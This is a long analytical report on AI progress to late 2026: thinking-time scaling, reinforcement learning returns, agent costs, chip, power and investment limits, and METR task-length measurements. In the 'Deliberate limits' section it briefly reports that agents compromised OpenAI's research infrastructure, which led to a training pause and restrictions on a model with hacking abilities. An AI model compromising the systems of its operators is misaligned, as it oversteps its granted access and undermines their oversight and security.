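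Researchers are still debating whether to use one long chain of reasoning or several shorter ones, according to *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models* (Laber, Shafi and colleagues, 2026). Van Duijn and colleagues cite evidence that a small model that uses its thinking time well can beat a larger one on hard reasoning tasks, but they add that the gains depend on the task and on how the system checks its answers.

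### How reinforcement learning makes long reasoning useful

A model fresh from pretraining gains little from a large thinking budget because it has mostly learned to imitate finished text. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and error to make better use of that budget. Cheng, Huang and colleagues applied a typical procedure to two small open models in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026). At each training step, the model received 512 problems and wrote 16 attempts at each, of up to 16,384 tokens. The algorithm compared each attempt's reward with the average for that problem, then made the text of the better attempts more likely. Over 200 steps, the model made about 1.6 million attempts.

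If attempts that include a check succeed slightly more often than attempts that don't, checking becomes more common over many attempts, even though nobody tells the model which part of an attempt was useful. A model can learn to keep working on a hard problem rather than guess in the same way.

Cheng and colleagues asked whether this training teaches a model new ways to reason or helps it choose better among those it already has. In most cases, the trained model was more accurate on a single attempt but solved fewer problems than the original when each had 1,024 attempts per problem. Across 240 questions, one model's average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. These results suggest that training made good strategies more frequent and displaced some rare ones that a few problems needed.

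One exception was a planning task where the original model rarely succeeded. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's responses also used a strategy that had not appeared in the original's 16 attempts at the same question. Those strategies might have appeared in more attempts, so this is weak evidence that training produced them. Companies also train much larger models for much longer, and the results may differ there.

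Even if reinforcement learning only changes how often a model uses each strategy, it is valuable because it lets a customer get an answer in one attempt that would otherwise take many attempts and a reliable checker.

### Why equal gains cost ever larger multiples

On many tests, each tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy by roughly the same number of percentage points. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* gives a rule of thumb that a hundredfold increase in inference compute often takes a reasoning model from about 20% to about 80%. By this rule, a model that scored 20% with 1,000 tokens per problem would score about 50% with 10,000 and 80% with 100,000. The second 30-point gain takes 90,000 extra tokens per problem, ten times as many as the first.

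The main reason is that problems differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose a test has equal numbers of problems that a model solves once in 10 attempts, once in 100 and once in 1,000. Solving most of the first group takes about 10 attempts per problem, most of the second about 100, and most of the third about 1,000. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about the same number of solved problems. The same is true of a single chain of thought if problems that need 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens are equally common.

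A straight line on such a graph is poor evidence of skilful reasoning, because blind repetition also produces one. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart*, Ord guesses that o1 did better than brute force but finds little evidence of this in the data OpenAI released.

The line also has to level off eventually, since no score can exceed 100%, and it often does so much earlier. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two open models with 32 billion parameters on competition maths, with budgets of 500 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked at 12,000 tokens and then fell. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found sharply diminishing returns above a moderate effort setting in every model family it examined. At maximum effort, GPT-5.2 did worse on a coding test and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on a science test. A model that already has the right answer may abandon it if it keeps thinking. High effort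 still helped with competition maths but made little difference on questions that mostly required recall.

A larger model may need as much thinking as a smaller one to solve the same problem. Laber and colleagues gave five models from one family simple tasks of adjustable size, such as adding a list of numbers. The largest model could typically handle lists of about 360 numbers and the smallest about 26. But when both got a problem right, they wrote about the same amount. These were small, older models trained in the same way, so the finding does not rule out savings from better training.

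### How much of the progress came from thinking time

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), Ord tried to separate the gains due to reinforcement learning from those due to longer output. He compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the earlier model he assumed it was built on. He credited reinforcement learning with the improvement when both models used the same number of tokens. The rest came from letting the reasoning model write more, up to about 30 times as much.

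| Test | Gain with the same number of tokens | Further gain from more tokens | Share from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard maths problems (MATH level 5) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Competition maths (OTIS Mock AIME) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch AI researchers had used the same data to credit about half of the gain to each source. Ord's method is better because it accounts for Sonnet 3.7 writing about twice as much as its predecessor even with thinking switched off. Still, the shares come from a single pair of models and can be misleading. The earlier model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without reinforcement learning, so the second column also depends on training, as Ord notes. He established that customers had to pay for many more tokens to get most of the benefit.

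That conclusion was influential. Wiblin told his audience in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (January 2026) that more than two thirds of reasoning models' improvement came from extra thinking time. He thought developers could not repeat this gain soon. They could go from no thinking to a minute per question, but the world did not have enough chips for 10 or 100 minutes in ordinary use.

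By July he had partly retracted this. An analysis of METR's tests by Redwood Research had found that as agents completed longer tasks, a success still cost around 3% of what a person would cost. Models were writing hundreds or thousands of times as much as a few years earlier, mainly because they were doing bigger jobs, which also take a person longer. Inference scaling is a worrying explanation for progress only if AI's cost rises *relative to* the cost of a person doing the same work, and on these tests it did not.

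Models also seem to be improving at reasoning they do not write down. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that the difficulty of the problems models can solve within one forward pass (the single run through the network that produces one token) appears to be rising exponentially. Reinforcement learning does not seem to be the cause, and the trend may depend on larger models. If the trend continues, tasks that once needed long written reasoning will need much less. Non-reasoning models have also kept improving on the Epoch Capabilities Index, though more slowly, so thinking time cannot explain all of the progress.

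Ord's claim therefore holds for the first step from ordinary models to reasoning models. It is a poor account of progress since then.

### Returns to reinforcement learning

If thinking takes a lot of compute every time a model is used, developers would prefer to improve the model once, through more reinforcement learning. Ord argues that this takes a lot of compute too. In OpenAI's launch charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score on a maths competition from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

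Later models fitted the pattern. Ord estimates that o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and it matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens. This was a good trade while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. If it went from 1% of pretraining compute to 10%, total training compute rose by less than a tenth, and every later answer of the same quality took about two thirds fewer tokens. But a chart from xAI suggested that its Grok 4 had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. At that level, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

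Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) offers one reason for the poor returns. In pretraining, a model gains information from every token, about 3 bits each for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens before it learns whether it succeeded, which is at most one bit of information. On tasks that take a person an hour or more, it may write a million tokens first. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning therefore provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

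The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only an upper limit on what a model can learn. As Ord acknowledges, one bit about whether a solution worked may be worth more than many bits about the wording of a hasty internet comment, and developers can award partial credit. Nor would a constant penalty explain why returns diminish faster. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much compute, its curve on a logarithmic graph would be further to the right but just as steep. The curve would flatten only if the penalty grew during training, as it might when attempts get longer.

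Epoch AI's reply to Ord agrees that more thinking is often the more compute-efficient way to improve at tasks a model can already sometimes do. Epoch doubts the 10,000-fold figure, which comes from slopes drawn through a few points on charts that give little detail about the underlying runs. Better methods can also change the slope. In a study that Epoch cites, an improved recipe gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one, though at a far smaller scale than o1's.

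*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that success during this training follows an S-curve:

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the success rate, *R*₀ the rate at the start and *C* the compute. *C*ₘ is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, *B* sets how steeply the success rate rises, and *A* is the ceiling on that rate. With a fixed recipe, more compute eventually stops helping, which is even worse than Ord's straight line. But a new recipe or a wider range of tasks can raise the ceiling, and much of the companies' work since o3 has gone into new kinds of task.

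Ord was probably right that reinforcement learning uses compute inefficiently and that the easiest gains would run out. He also expected it to produce narrower abilities than pretraining did, which fits Wiblin's observation that the early reasoning models excelled at maths and code but could not book a flight. But pretraining began to deliver large gains again in 2026 (see *Does more training still buy more capability?*), so Ord's broader conclusion, that longer thinking was the only form of scaling left because pretraining had stalled, has not held up.

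### What an hour of an agent's work costs

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, calculated an hourly wage for AI in December 2025. He divided the cost of a task by the time the task would take a person, using a chart METR had published with its GPT-5 results. A human software engineer cost about $120 an hour.

| Agent | Cost per human hour on easier tasks | Cost per human hour near its limit |
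|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

Agents fail about half the time near their limits, so $350 an hour is a bad deal. Ord also found that models with longer time horizons tended to cost more per hour. He called this "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If they are, agents in ordinary use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

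Ord acknowledged serious weaknesses in his analysis. The chart covered only a few models, he did not plot cost against release date, and METR was apparently still estimating OpenAI's prices, with estimates that may have been several times too high. Redwood later found that agents cost a steady 3% of what people cost, which contradicts the claim that hourly costs are rising. At $120 an hour for an engineer, 3% is $3.60, well within the range of Ord's figures for easier tasks. So agents are usually much cheaper than people in both analyses. Redwood's is the better evidence on the trend, although Wiblin cautions that it is one analysis of one set of tests.

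Cost still rises steeply near each model's limit. METR keeps spending until performance levels off, so its time horizons describe the best an agent can do regardless of cost. A business that wants good value has to give the agent shorter tasks or wait for a better model.

Wiblin notes that when an AI costs 3% as much as a person, a company could let it think 30 times as long about something important and still pay no more than it would pay a person. By Ord's rule of thumb, that would add about 44 points on a test where the model's score was rising steeply with thinking time. On many tasks the gain would be much smaller, and a company could make this increase only once before the AI cost more than a person.

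### Prices in late 2026

In November 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 each cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output, according to AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that tracks AI prices. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.75 and $3.75. The output from fifty attempts of 100,000 tokens each would therefore cost $250 with Astra and about $19 with Flash. Paying a person $120 an hour to spend six minutes checking each attempt would cost $600, so parallel attempts are most attractive where a computer can do the checking.

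The hardest tests are much more expensive. ARC-AGI-3, from the non-profit ARC Prize, puts a model in unfamiliar game-like environments with no instructions. Claude Opus 4.6 had led the ranking with a score of 0.50% before GPT-6 Astra nearly solved the test. R&D World reported that one Astra run cost $26,098 and another, which used a tool to manage the model's growing record of the game, cost $18,817. In the cheaper run, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of the levels it completed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes using few moves from using little computing power, since a model can learn quickly from experience and still need a great deal of computation to do so.

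Fewer figures are public for the compute used in original research. When Wiblin reviewed OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in July, the company had not revealed how much compute it had used on that problem or on others that its model failed to solve. Ordinary researchers could use such a system much sooner if a proof like this cost $1,000 than if it cost $10 million.

The price of a given level of ability falls fast. In an example from Epoch AI, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens in April 2025 to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Because the newer model's tokens cost more, the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimates that prices in general fall five- to tenfold a year. Developers achieve this by training small models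 to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely and running them on better chips.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that prices fell by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, but Epoch now considers it weak evidence about reasoning models because it didn't account for how many tokens they use. Even the newer estimate of the decline may be too high, because small models that imitate large ones tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work, and a model may need to be above a certain size to be a good agent.

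In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices halved about every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, but did not clearly decline for flagships. Reasoning models cost 31.5 times as much as others on average. The lack of a clear decline for flagships is compatible with Epoch's estimate, because a flagship's price buys more ability each year.

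### If AI can do a job but costs too much

High costs delay the use of an ability more than they prevent it. Suppose an AI costs ten times as much as a person when it first becomes able to do a job. If its price falls five- to tenfold a year, it will match the person's cost in 12 to 17 months. Starting from 100 times the cost, it would take two to three years. Forecasts that base the date of mass use only on a capability chart will be too early by about that much, plus the time organisations need to adapt.

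The delay should be shortest inside AI companies. They pay their researchers extremely well and can run their own models without paying a retail markup, so an agent that is too expensive for an insurance office may be worth the cost to them. The high cost of thinking time therefore weakens the mainstream forecast's claim about ordinary computer work more than its claim about AI research. The section *How much is AI speeding up AI research today?* covers what AI companies' researchers spend.

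It also matters for the faster view, because the number of automated researchers a company can run depends on how much compute each one uses. If good research took 30 times as much thinking as a company had planned, chips meant for a million automated researchers would support about 33,000. That is still far more researchers than any company employs, but research would speed up less. The same chips would also have to run the researchers' experiments (see *Can money, chips, power and data keep growing?*).

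### What would settle the question

METR could resolve much of the dispute by publishing the cost of completing tasks of several lengths with each model it tests. If newer models complete longer tasks at the same percentage of human cost, progress does not depend on ever higher spending. If models can complete the longest tasks only at 50% or 100% of human cost, Ord's warning will apply. The costs should include failed attempts and the time people spend checking the work, and the tasks should include untidy work as well as software.

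Developers could measure the returns to reinforcement learning by training copies of one base model with different amounts of it and testing each copy with the same thinking budgets. They have probably done so already, but they treat the results as trade secrets. For mathematics and science, the most informative number would be the total compute used on all the problems a model tried, including those it failed to solve.

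## Can money, chips, power and data keep growing?

Longer training and longer thinking use the same chips, so AI companies can increase both only while the supply of chips keeps growing. *AI in 2030* found no compelling reason for that growth to stop this decade. Since then, the supply has grown slightly faster than Epoch projected, but the companies buying the chips have run out of spare cash.

The table gives growth rates and the earliest limit that Epoch AI foresees for each input. The rates for training compute and chips come from Epoch's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the rate for spending comes from Epoch's analysis of company accounts. The rates for power and data come from Epoch's older study.

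| Input | Growth per year | Earliest limit |
|---|---|---|
| Compute of leading training runs | 5× | Around 2027, when longer runs stop being worthwhile |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5× | Already here: memory is scarce, probably through 2027 |
| Electric power for frontier AI | 2.1× | None expected before 2030 |
| Capital spending of five large technology companies | 1.7× | Third quarter of 2026, when it would overtake their operating cash flow |
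| Training data | 2.7× | Possibly before 2030 for human-written text, later for data as a whole |

Training compute has been able to grow faster than the chip supply because each run used only a small part of it, about 2.5% of the world's installed capacity when Epoch AI wrote *AI in 2030*. Developers have also made their runs longer. Epoch AI finds that training time has grown about 1.4× a year, but that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense because a developer who started later could use better chips and methods. Once runs stop getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from 5× a year to about 3.6× unless developers added chips faster.

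The 5× rate also fits the years up to early 2025 much better than it fits 2026. Epoch has little data on closed models after early 2025, and the largest training run it knew of in July 2026 was still the one for Grok 4, a July 2025 model, at about 5 × 10^26 calculations. McCandlish's disclosure that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 calculations suggests that some leading developers were not trying to match the trend.

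### What a run 64 times larger would need

If the compute used for the largest training run grows fourfold a year for three years, it will be 4³ = 64 times as large. From Grok 4's level, that would be about 3 × 10^28 calculations.

If an H100, the Nvidia chip that Epoch AI uses as its unit of computing power, performs 4 × 10^14 useful calculations a second, a training run the size of Grok 4's would occupy about 145,000 of them for 100 days. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of 700,000 H100s, cost $35 billion and draws 1.1 gigawatts (GW), or $50,000 and 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

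Newer chips will make each calculation cheaper and less energy-intensive. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports that performance per dollar has been rising 1.49-fold a year, and performance per unit of energy 1.34-fold. At these rates, the cost of a calculation falls by a factor of 3.3 over three years, and its energy use by a factor of 2.4.

| | Run the size of Grok 4's | 64 times larger, 100 days | 64 times larger, nine months |
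|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 145,000 | 9.3 million | 3.4 million |
| Cost of building the cluster | $7 billion | $140 billion | $52 billion |
| Power | 0.2 GW | 6 GW | 2.2 GW |

If the $140 billion cluster lasts four years, a 100-day training run takes up about 7% of its life, so that model's share of the cluster's cost is roughly $10 billion. Electricity at 6 cents per kilowatt-hour would add less than $1 billion. A developer could easily afford the electricity, but might struggle to secure the 6 GW of power needed. OpenAI's data centres had a total capacity of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025.

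### Chips

Customers had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that total grows 2.5-fold a year, it will pass 300 million by the end of 2028, and the larger run would need about 3% of it. Chip production is therefore unlikely to prevent a single run of this size and more likely to limit a company's other uses of compute, such as serving customers and running experiments.

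OpenAI and Anthropic have avoided this limit so far by taking a growing share of the world's chips. Epoch estimates that together they had 15–20% of working AI compute at the end of 2025. In Epoch's illustration, they start with 20% and quadruple their compute every year while world supply triples, so they reach about 80% within five years. The latest chip sales suggest they would reach that share sooner. If supply grows only 2.5-fold a year, the same calculation gives 80% in about three years, around the end of 2028.

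After that, the companies could quadruple their compute only if the whole industry quadrupled its compute too. Even with better chips, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, from $1 trillion in 2027 to about $7 trillion in 2029, or over a fifth of US GDP. Epoch concludes that compute's current growth cannot last unless AI transforms the economy first. It doesn't expect progress to stop then, because companies would still be adding chips and improving their methods.

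Individual components have already held back chip production. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the bottleneck in late 2024 was advanced packaging, the step that joins processors to their memory. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC then expanded its packaging lines, and from 2025 the bottleneck was high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor. All three major suppliers of this memory have effectively sold out, and the shortage should last through 2027. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three.

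The supply of processors could be the next limit. In 2024 and 2025 the four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the most advanced wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, so they could get more by outbidding makers of phones and PCs. But the trade body SEMI projects that advanced wafer capacity will grow only 14% a year, according to the forum post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*. If AI companies' demand for wafers doubled every year, they would need all of that capacity in about four years. In an interview that Longport reposted, the analyst Dylan Patel predicts an earlier limit, calling factory clean rooms the biggest bottleneck of 2026 and 2027 and suggesting that the machines that print the finest circuits may be next.

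AI chip output is still rising quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth in total sales is slowing, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Raw computing power understates what the new chips can do for agents, which depend heavily on memory and on connections between chips. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

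### Power and buildings

The world's AI chips needed over 10 GW of power in January 2026, roughly twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put AI's power consumption at tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state's. *AI in 2030* projects that AI data centres will use 1.2% or more of the world's electricity by 2030. The world can generate that much, but developers need it in a few places and at short notice.

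A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so most of the largest sites of 2028 are already under construction or on order. Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The current largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. At the same pace, the largest site would have 6 million by January 2028, but Meta's Hyperion, the largest future site that *Trends in AI* mentions, should have 3.7 million by then. This is an early sign that single sites will grow more slowly, although another company may build a larger one, and developers can spread one training run over several sites.

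Late construction is already affecting spending. Microsoft planned to spend $50 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but spent $45.2 billion because outside companies delivered computing capacity late, according to the Taiwanese site udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026).

### Who pays

Most of the money comes from a few very large technology companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft made capital investments of $359 billion in 2025 and, as of February, planned about $650 billion for 2026, according to Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026). Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that these plans had reached $720–740 billion by October. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, expects to add as much as $88 billion, and that several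 banks forecast $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027.

In June, Epoch projected from current trends that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow around the third quarter, which it did. Spending was growing 70% a year and cash flow 23%. Murugaboopathy (2026), in *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years*, reports that the five companies spent $556.9 billion over the first nine months of 2026 and generated $542.9 billion. A year earlier they had a surplus of $143.5 billion. Amazon spent almost 80% more in the third quarter than its operations brought in, and raised $48.1 billion of long-term debt.

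All five companies are profitable, and they can borrow or sell shares. But their spending now depends on lenders and investors, who can change their minds much faster than anyone can build a chip factory. On 30 October, after the companies published their results, the Nasdaq 100 companies lost more than $1 trillion in market value, though a poor forecast from Intel contributed. In a November survey by Bank of America, 52% of fund managers expected at least one of the big spenders to announce a cut within six months, according to PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026). The companies themselves plan to spend more. Alphabet, for example, expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027, up from about $200 billion.

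In the long run, revenue from AI has to justify the investment. OpenAI's revenue rose from $2 billion in 2023 to over $20 billion in 2025, and its computing capacity grew almost as fast, according to The Register's *OpenAI is still figuring out how to make money*. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. It gained another source of money when it floated on the stock market in November.

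That surge could not last at the same rate. Todd calculated in the spring that Anthropic's sales were growing 81-fold on an annualised basis and pointed out there was not enough compute to serve so many new customers. He also noted OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the industry's growth would slow if Anthropic could no longer take customers from its rival.

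In the worked example, whether a company can afford the $140 billion cluster depends heavily on how fast its revenue grows. Spread over four years, the cluster costs $35 billion a year. If the company's revenue started at $45 billion and tripled every year, it would reach about $400 billion after two years, and the cluster would take 9% of that year's revenue. If revenue grew only 50% a year, the cluster would take about a third.

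PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large US companies between May and July 2026, and 73% expected to raise their AI budgets over the next year, while none planned to cut them. However, many expected to wait years for a payoff, and the survey was done before share prices fell in the autumn.

### Text and tasks

Data is a less urgent problem than money, chips or power. If a developer increases model size and data equally, 64 times the compute requires only eight times the data, which means doubling the data every year for three years. Datasets have recently grown faster than that, by 2.7 times a year. Epoch thinks high-quality human text could run short before 2030, but it expects developers to make up the difference with images, video and model-generated text.

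Reinforcement learning depends more on tasks than on text. A model can attempt the same problem many times, so if a computer can score the answers, a developer can use much more compute with only slightly more material from people. Epoch expects specialist data for valuable problems to become more expensive, and there is no good public measure of how fast the supply of such tasks is growing.

### Deliberate limits

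Companies can also choose to slow down, which a forecast based on money and chips will miss. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026. That same month, Pachocki said no laboratory should keep scaling at maximum speed (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). In November, OpenAI proposed perplexity as a basis for shared limits, and Altman said he hoped the field could agree on them (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

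OpenAI's restrictions that summer provide rare data on the effects of limits. In July the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure and paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks. On 7 August it confined work on its Astra model to more secure systems after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reports that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop.

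These percentages imply that Astra-class work fell from about a quarter of the total to a tenth, while the total fell only about 2%. The restriction slowed work on one class of model but hardly reduced the company's use of compute. The figures cover one week and only some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning. Most of the Astra work just before the restriction tested safety improvements, so the comparison does not start from a normal week.

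A limit at one company could have a similar effect across the industry. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, and a rival could rent any that one of them gave up. Anthropic has already agreed to rent the whole of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre. An agreement among all the leading developers would be harder to get around. If the largest training run would otherwise grow fourfold a year, a six-month pause would halve its size at any later date. A six-month delay is modest for the mainstream forecast, but it could push some of the faster view's 2027 dates into 2028.

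### The first limit and how to recognise it

Chips are now the scarcest input, and memory is the scarcest part of the chip supply. The price of renting AI chips rose about 30% in early 2026 after years of falling about 30% a year, a sign that demand has outrun supply. The shortage has not stopped growth, and it should ease as memory makers open new production lines. Money is the most likely cause of a real slowdown before 2029, because the largest investors already spend more than they earn from operations.

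Rental prices can help distinguish a supply shortage from weak demand. If companies spend less than they planned while rents stay high, they probably cannot get enough chips or buildings, which was Microsoft's problem in the third quarter. If they cut their plans for 2027 and rents fall too, customers or investors have lost interest. Unsold stock at memory makers would be further evidence of weaker demand.

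## Do task-length measurements predict success at real work?

AI companies will recover what they are spending on chips only if agents can do work that customers value. The best-known evidence of progress toward this is METR's time horizon, which rates agents by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. By February 2026 the best model could complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. In November, however, Ramez Naam calculated from company data that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes, and agents at Google only on tasks that take about 9 minutes.

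### How METR measures a time horizon

Benchmarks saturate so quickly that no single one can track progress over many years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains how METR avoided this problem by combining three sets of tasks on one scale. One set contains 66 fragments of a software developer's work that take 1 to 30 seconds each. RE-Bench contains machine learning problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. HCAST, a larger collection, provides most of the tasks that take minutes or hours.

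METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases a task's length on how long people take to complete it. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average, gives them roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work fast. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. Failed attempts do not count, which can make a task that most people fail look shorter than it should. For tasks without reliable timings, METR uses experts' estimates.

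METR then connects the model to a harness, adjusts the harness on a small practice set, and runs the agent six times on each task in the main set. A computer scores the results. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the task's length:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the 50% horizon (the task length at which *P* is one half) and *b* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon, where *P* is 0.8, is *h* × 4^(−1/*b*).

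The 12 hours in a 12-hour horizon is the time a task takes a person, not the time the agent runs. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people. METR would treat 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task.

### A steep trend and a worn-out test

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR revised the measurements in January 2026, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision left the estimated doubling time for the whole period at 196 days. It shortened the estimate from 165 days to 131 (a little over four months) for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

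Only the tasks and the software that ran them had changed, but GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, and those of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Forecasts also depend heavily on the choice of trend. Going from a 16-hour horizon to a 167-hour one, about a working month, takes 3.4 doublings, which would take 10 months at the fastest of these rates and 22 months at the slowest.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Range of uncertainty |
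|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

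The range for Opus 4.6 covers more than three and a half doublings, or over 14 months of progress at one doubling every four months. METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy" (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To find the upper limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, but Opus 4.6 could do some of the hardest ones. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that there are few long tasks and that their lengths are more often guessed. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest.

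The tasks became too easy during the first half of 2026. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* called even the expanded set "now nearly saturated". In May, METR published its result for Mythos Preview with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks are that long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Solving one more of those five raises the success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

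Each doubling of the time horizon may also not represent the same improvement in ability. In October, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. A model therefore needs a much smaller improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the growth between GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 must come from crossing this range, but that does not explain the growth from Sonnet 3.7 to Opus 4.5, when the horizon was entirely above 30 minutes and still doubled about every four months.

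Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's most recent measurements on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

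### What the 80% horizon reveals about failure

In the simplest model of an unreliable agent, the agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. Its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is then e^(−λ*t*), where λ is the failure rate. This chance is 80% when *t* is ln(1/0.8)/λ, or 0.223/λ, and 50% when *t* is ln 2/λ, or 0.693/λ. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.223/0.693, or about 0.32, of the 50% horizon.

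Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was only about a fifth of the 50% horizon. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, gives METR's original figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.18. A constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 44 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's original horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes and 27 minutes, a ratio of 0.09, and a constant failure rate would have put the 80% horizon at 93 minutes.

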